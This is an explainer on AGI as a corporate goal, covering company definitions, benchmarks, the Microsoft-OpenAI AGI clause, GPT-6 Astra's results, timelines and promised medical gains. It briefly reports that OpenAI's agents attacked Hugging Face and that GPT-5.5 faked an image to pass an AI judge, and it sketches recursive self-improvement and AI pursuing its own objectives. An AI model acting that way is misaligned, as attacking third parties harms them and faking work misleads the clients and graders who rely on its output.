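# Artificial General Intelligence as a Company Goal: The Hopes and the Existential Fears

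## Who is trying to build AGI, and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work, meaning roughly any work a person can do with a computer, a telephone and a library. A chess program does not count, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. The exact threshold is disputed, and companies define it differently. Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build AGI. Their leaders expect it to bring cures and abundance but also warn that it could go very badly.

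### Where the goal came from

The goal of building machines with human-level intelligence is about as old as AI research. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That did not happen, funders lost patience more than once, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to narrower problems such as speech recognition and avoided talk of human-level machines. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a short explainer from a non-profit that tests AI systems, quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The researchers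 Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel took up the phrase around 2002 and popularized it.

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, did not want Google to be the only one to build AGI. In 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Suleyman now heads Microsoft's AI division. So the American effort is largely the work of one small circle of people who kept falling out or moving on. Meta, the owner of Facebook, adopted the goal later and came from outside that circle. In China, the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the declared purpose of building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in early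 2025 that AGI was his company's first objective.

The most recent change at the top came in August 2026. As Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported, Hassabis gave up daily management and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. The main companies now look like this:

| Company | What it is | Who leads it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT | Sam Altman, chief executive; Greg Brockman, president | GPT, including GPT-6 Astra |
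| Anthropic | Offshoot of OpenAI, recently on the stock market | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Claude, including Opus 5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent | Koray Kavukcuoglu; Demis Hassabis is chair | Gemini 4 |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook and Instagram | Mark Zuckerberg, with Alexandr Wang as head of AI | Muse |
| xAI | Musk's AI company | Elon Musk | Grok |
| DeepSeek | Chinese laboratory that lets anyone download its models | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V4.1 |

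Declaring AGI as a goal is partly advertising, since it helps companies attract staff and investors. But the declarations are consistent and backed by very large sums. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Morris's November 2026 write-up of an interview, Kavukcuoglu described reaching AGI first as his laboratory's fixed compass. Alphabet plans to spend $205 billion on AI this year, though some of that would go on data centres anyway because Google sells cloud computing. Its shares lost half a trillion dollars of value in a day when investors balked at the plan. Hassabis told his staff in August that he thinks AGI is close.

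The companies differ more in their terms than in their aim. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. OpenAI's leaders have begun to talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI says it wants to approach superintelligence under agreed limits. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that Wang at Meta talks in the same terms. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes how these companies are also asking governments to slow them down, a puzzle that a later section discusses.

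### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in the table are essentially large language models, which are neural networks, or formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. They take in text and give a probability for each word that might come next.

Pretraining sets those numbers. Engineers gather trillions of words of text and code, have the network predict the next word of a passage, and adjust all the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. They repeat this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Nobody teaches the network grammar or chemistry directly, but it learns a good deal of both because they help it predict the next word.

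The usual measure for this stage is perplexity. To calculate it, researchers average −log *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the network gave to each actual next word, and raise *e* to the power of that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the network's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants companies to use it, alongside other tests, to set thresholds for safety checks. The comparison to IQ seems generous, because low perplexity shows that a network predicts text well but not what it will do when given a task.

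A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the grader can be a program that runs the result and checks whether it works. The method has produced its gains in coding and mathematics because results there can be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing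 a new research direction.

The developers choose what to reward. They do not write the habits that earn the reward, and they learn about those afterwards, by testing.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person directing each one. Software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes out an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

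Engineers call the software surrounding a model a harness. A test score reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026 with a harness that OpenAI's rivals could not use, and 62.7% with a neutral one.

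### Superintelligence, self-improvement, alignment, existential risk

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A Google DeepMind analysis, summarised in Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must consistently beat whole teams of specialists, including at research that now takes years. The analysis describes four routes from AGI to that level. Developers could add computing power and data, find new designs, coordinate very large numbers of agents, or let AI systems improve their successors.

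That last route is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A simplified example shows why it worries people. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next one then takes six months, the one after that three, and any number of generations fits inside two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation still takes a year and progress doesn't speed up. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and on bottlenecks, meaning steps that limit the whole process however fast the other steps become. The supply of chips could be one. According to the DeepMind analysis, the loop can also stall where researchers lack a reliable way to tell whether the new system is better.

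Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to match. Alignment is separate from competence, so a very capable system can be badly aligned. This distinction became more of a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second kind includes futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose their say in what happens.

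### What the systems can do in late 2026

The most quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. To find it, the researchers time people on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against task length, and find where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and the agent itself may work for only a few minutes.

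*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put o3, an OpenAI model of that year, at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks of about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

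The work-week figure is only a rough guide to what the models can do. Most of the human times in the new test set are estimates, and the models did worse on some tasks METR added that call for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none good enough to use, but they rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline. A year earlier, every model had fallen clearly short.

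OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at work given to them by the company's own researchers. In October, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These estimates suggest that agents at OpenAI succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a human a few hours, far less than a week.

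The writer and investor Ramez Naam has emphasised this gap most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the difference arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with checkable answers. If messy work improves as fast as tidy work, a 33-fold gap is a lag of only five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's current pace. Naam's more important claim is that messy work is improving more slowly, and that the gap widened between June and October. That claim rests on a few months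 of data from one company, so it gives reason to doubt the steep forecasts but does not yet refute them.

Scores are lower still on tests from outside the AI companies. On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test made up of long, realistic tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters blocked some of the work, which probably lowered the scores. The choice of tasks probably did too, because they came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have some interest in finding what models cannot do.

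The remaining measure concerns the self-improvement loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of eleven weeks that four METR researchers spent at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarized in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), is that AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in the research itself.

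Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. It seems that AI now helps meaningfully to build AI, but that nobody has yet shown a self-reinforcing loop. OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research.

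### One premise, two hopes and three fears

The main hopes and fears about AGI all start from the premise that one of these companies builds a machine that does most of what people do with their minds, and soon has many copies of it because software is easy to copy. Each hope or fear also needs further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

Research is cognitive work, so AGI could do it, which is why people hope it will bring cures and discoveries. Labour is a large part of what most things cost, so the hope of abundance is that cheap machine labour could make most things cheap. The same substitution raises the fear of mass unemployment, because employers who can rent AGI may stop paying people. METR treats that outcome as open and considers the crucial question to be whether demand for human labour can last when machine workers are plentiful.

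Persuasion is also work that people are paid to do. A machine that does it better than people, in private conversations with millions at once, raises the fear of manipulation. A machine that takes over the work of companies, armies and ministries needs access to their money, systems and powers. If its objectives differ from those of the people it works for, it has the skill and the means to pursue its own instead.

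## What the companies mean by AGI

These hopes and fears depend on somebody building AGI, so it matters what counts as AGI. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that the company's latest model may already qualify, while its chief executive has called the term irrelevant marketing. Companies and researchers define AGI differently. OpenAI defines it by paid work, its contract with Microsoft once defined it by profit, and other definitions use skill or the ability to learn.

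### Paid work, skill and learning

The most influential definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work without a person directing each step and do most paid work better than people. The definition is not limited to work at a computer. Journalists often paraphrase it loosely, in ways that can change which systems qualify. Fortune (2025) referred to most valuable "cognitive tasks", done as well as a human or better, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, referred to all valuable work.

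Labour replacement is therefore part of what OpenAI means by AGI, although people tend to discuss lost jobs as a possible side effect. Under the Charter, a machine that did most jobs well would be AGI even if it discovered nothing, but one that cured cancer and could do little else would not. OpenAI meets its goal when an employer who cares only about the quality of the work would pick the machine for most jobs. The employer might still keep the person, because the machine costs more, the law requires a human signature or customers like dealing with people. So the definition entails that most workers have become replaceable in principle, but not that they will be laid off.

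Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the value judgement in this definition. She told the magazine Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Looking after an elderly parent, for example, counts when a nurse is paid to do it but not when a daughter does it for free.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which drops the reference to work. Johnson objects that nobody can measure this without first specifying which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. In 2024, the company drew up a five-tier scale of progress towards AGI (Fortune, 2024). The scale starts with chatbots and ends with systems that can do the work of a whole organisation.

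*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system is general if it reaches its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It treats autonomy as a separate scale, so a system that only answers questions could count as AGI under this definition but not under the Charter's.

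*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the psychological theory behind many intelligence tests, to divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. It's not obvious that hearing should count as much as reasoning, but this definition produces a number and shows where a system falls short.

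The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that could do every existing job after training but needed a thousand attempts to learn a new card game would not be AGI.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties. The system has Nobel-level intelligence and can work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including a mouse, a keyboard and internet access. It has no body, but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its many copies work independently or together, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up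 as a country of geniuses in a data centre. This is a much higher bar than matching the median skilled adult, and most of his predictions about medicine rely on the speed and number of copies as well as on intelligence.

Meta and Microsoft have each qualified the term "superintelligence". In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their goals. He contrasts this with companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work, which sounds like a description of OpenAI's Charter. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), written for Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman calls for very capable systems that stay within limits, work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and always serve people. Both texts focus on whom the AI should serve, but neither gives a testable threshold,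 so they work better as statements of product strategy than as definitions.

### A contract that depended on the word

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would stop at AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause changed in later announcements.

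The Charter's definition was a poor basis for a contract because no accountant could check whether it had been met. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely, according to Fortune. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI financially at Microsoft's expense.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under the two companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this condition came on top of the work-based definition. The sum reflects what OpenAI had promised its investors and does not measure intelligence. A company could reach it with a decent chatbot and enough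 subscribers, or build a brilliant machine and never reach it because it gave the machine away. The wording also left room for argument, because the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also made such a declaration less consequential, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and the revenue share would also continue until the panel confirmed AGI. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman published his humanist manifesto nine days later. In February 2026,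 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms were still in effect.

These terms stood for two more months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to confirm this in September. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report in which Brockman says that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger and calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, the panel would have had to rule on the claim, and both companies' finances would have depended on the ruling.

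### OpenAI's mission statement and principles

OpenAI's account of its purpose has changed too. American non-profits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In the 2016 version, OpenAI aimed to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its own plans openly.

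OpenAI dropped the language about openness from the mission statement in its tax filings in 2018. In 2021 it replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying AI itself. A year later it added the word "safely". In the 2024 filing, it cut the statement to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and removed the references to safety and financial return.

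This is less bad than it looks, because the 2024 sentence is close to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which still has a section on long-term safety. But the old line about financial return was a constraint, at least on paper, and the Charter has nothing as blunt. The 2024 sentence also makes AGI part of the mission, whereas in 2016 OpenAI could in theory have fulfilled its purpose without anyone building AGI.

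On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft agreement, Sam Altman published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In the main addition, Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, and that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He also suggests that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share the value AI creates. He expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the Charter's promise, examined in a later section, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first.

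*Our principles* does not define AGI, and it lets OpenAI revise the principles as long as the company explains why. Altman says, for instance, that OpenAI might at times trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. This flexibility seems sensible for a technology nobody can predict, but it also makes it hard to hold OpenAI to its principles.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told Forlini and other reporters that AGI had come bit by bit, though he had once expected one big moment. OpenAI's launch materials do not claim that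 the company has reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Altman has been less consistent. In a podcast interview shortly before the launch, Information Age reports, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He had earlier told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this spiritually and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. On another podcast, which Windows Central covered, he said of AGI that "we never defined that", although the Charter's definition had been on OpenAI's website for years.

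These are some of Astra's results. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, except for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which is ARC Prize's figure for its neutral harness. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous best model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's best at the time.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | – |
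| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with many steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer (partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 60.3% | 59.9% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many fields | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of several tests | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
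| ARC-AGI-3, neutral harness | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% | 7.8% | – |

OpenAI chose most of these tests and reports each model's best score at any effort setting. Even so, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on the composite index, where it gained 0.3 points over its predecessor. If Astra is AGI because of its breadth, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 isn't. Astra's large gains are in mathematics, workflow automation and puzzle games.

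The best available test of the Charter's definition is the Remote Labor Index, which checks whether agents can do real freelance jobs well enough for a paying client. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. People compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1. One brief asked for a 3D model of a client's ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts but still looked unprofessional close up.

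That update does not include Astra, which scores more than twice as high as Fable 5 on AutomationBench. If Astra also did twice as well on the index, it would complete about 32% of the projects, whereas the Charter asks for better-than-human performance on most work. The index also leaves out physical jobs and any work that depends on knowing an organisation from the inside. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on tests like this one would not show that AI can automate whole professions, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. Astra falls well short of the Charter's standard, but after a sixfold rise in scores in under a year, this assessment could soon be out of date.

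Automatic grading can make such results look much better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and tuned it on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice.

Astra also appears to fail the profit test. OpenAI was losing money when the $100 billion figure became public and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

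*Levels of AGI* gives a more generous answer. Astra is far above the median skilled adult in parts of mathematics. It helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. But a "competent" AGI must reach the median on most non-physical tasks, and the freelance results suggest that current models don't. Astra is probably between "emerging" and "competent", with very uneven skills.

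Under the Hendrycks definition, the main obstacle is memory. A system that scores zero for storing long-term memories cannot get above 90%, however good it is at everything else. Astra can partly compensate by keeping notes during long coding sessions and searching its earlier work. But *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, notes that Astra lost what it had learned during the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles at the end of each run. Most jobs require workers to remember what they learned on previous days.

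Memory also explains much of the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize's neutral harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the neutral harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions.

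OpenAI has a point, because a person playing a new game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. The second harness therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, and the neutral one for comparing companies. Many reports mixed the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did this and says the two neutral-harness scores are the proper comparison. The jump between those scores is still enormous. With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

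ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, whereas the definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because the G stands for "general". He told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

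Amodei's list is even harder to meet. Astra has the interfaces and perhaps, in mathematics, the brilliance. But it barely improved on its predecessor in the life sciences, and its score of 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test, is lower than one would expect from a Nobel laureate in biology. METR's latest time horizon, about a week of human work, is near the lower end of the task lengths Amodei has in mind. Running millions of copies also seems some way off. OpenAI told Forlini that it limited the initial release partly to scale up its computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model".

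The most prominent voices on the other side are Jensen Huang and Forrester. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch without defining it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester had written down its criteria a year earlier, and it accuses critics such as Marcus of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. That accusation is partly fair, since Amodei's list and some of Marcus's demands ask for more than most people can do. But Forrester's lowest grade of AGI only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, so it need be neither general nor autonomous, and many earlier systems would probably have qualified.

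So Astra counts as AGI only under very loose definitions, or under "generally smarter than humans", where everyone can decide for themselves.

### Whether AGI is a good research goal

Some researchers think the field should drop AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal leads researchers into six traps. The shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. The goal encourages bad science, because nobody can design a good experiment around a vague target. It presents political choices, such as which work to automate, as neutral technical ones. Money and circumstance determine which goals are pursued, with little regard to merit. The promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. The people who will live with the technology have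 little say in the goal. The paper recommends pursuing a larger number of more specific goals and including more people in choosing them.

The Microsoft clause is good evidence for the first of these complaints. Two companies with skilled lawyers and billions of dollars at stake could not agree on a workable meaning of AGI, and eventually removed the word from the deal. Johnson's criticism of "economically valuable work" supports the complaint about hidden politics.

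A defender of the goal can answer the charge of bad science. Hendrycks's ten abilities and ARC Prize's games are specific, and their results have surprised their own designers. ARC Prize expected AI systems to need far more moves than people even when they succeeded, and it openly reported that Astra's results proved this wrong. Aiming for generality has also worked in engineering. A single model trained on many kinds of data now writes code, translates and proves theorems, often better than systems designed for one of these jobs. Vague goals are also common in science. Medical researchers have no agreed definition of "health", but they can still pursue it by measuring specific things such as blood pressure.

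The reply works for AGI as a loose direction for research, but less well for AGI as a company goal, because a company can benefit from the vagueness. Walsh suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. A company that never sets a threshold for AGI can announce progress whenever it wants, and can call the term meaningless when a critic asks for proof.

### When it might arrive

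Predicted dates for AGI differ partly because people expect different rates of progress and partly because they mean different things by the term. Brockman and Huang date AGI to September 2026. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away but might take much longer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman's rivals expected this even sooner. Demis Hassabis spoke in 2025 of five to ten years, then told his staff this August that AGI was close.

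These forecasts come from people who see unreleased models before anyone else and who also need investors. Opinions in the industry can also change quickly. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years. Fortune (2025) reported that by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, and Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

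Researchers without a company to promote have mostly given later dates. One exception is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems overtake the best human researchers during 2027. The largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the only model in this section that existed. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060, so the forecast is not very firm.

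In the same survey, the even-odds date for machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two answers ought to be close together, but rewording the question moved the date by 69 years.

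## The hope of cures and discoveries

AI company leaders often start with medicine when they explain why AGI is worth building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began his career as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

### What the leaders promise

Amodei has also made the most detailed promise. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted in October 2024 that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admitted that he had no rigorous method for drawing up this list and that the details would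 almost certainly be wrong.

That prediction counts from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) left out this condition and wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". That means 2031–2036, the same range as the seven to twelve years he gave in 2024 on an aggressive timeline. So he is still on that timeline, in which powerful AI arrives about now.

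Demis Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, maybe within a decade or so. He also hopes for new sources of energy. Sam Altman has talked more about science in general. His essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) made a forecast that is easier to check, predicting that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that can work out novel insights.

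### Marginal returns to intelligence

The argument behind these promises has four premises:

1. A shortage of good thinking is the main thing that holds science back.
2. AGI would make good thinking cheap and plentiful.
3. The remaining steps, such as experiments and clinical trials, can go faster too.
4. The results will reach the people who need them.

Amodei does not believe that more thinking always helps. He borrows the economic concept of marginal return, which is the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei wants people to treat intelligence as one such input and ask, for each task, how much being smarter would help and how soon.

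Amodei lists five things that can make extra intelligence less useful. Some processes in the outside world are slow. Cells take days to grow, and some human studies take decades. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments get in the way, sometimes for good reason. Physical laws also set absolute limits. Amodei expects these limits to be most restrictive at first and less so as AI systems find ways around them. For example, AI systems might develop cell tests that replace slow animal experiments.

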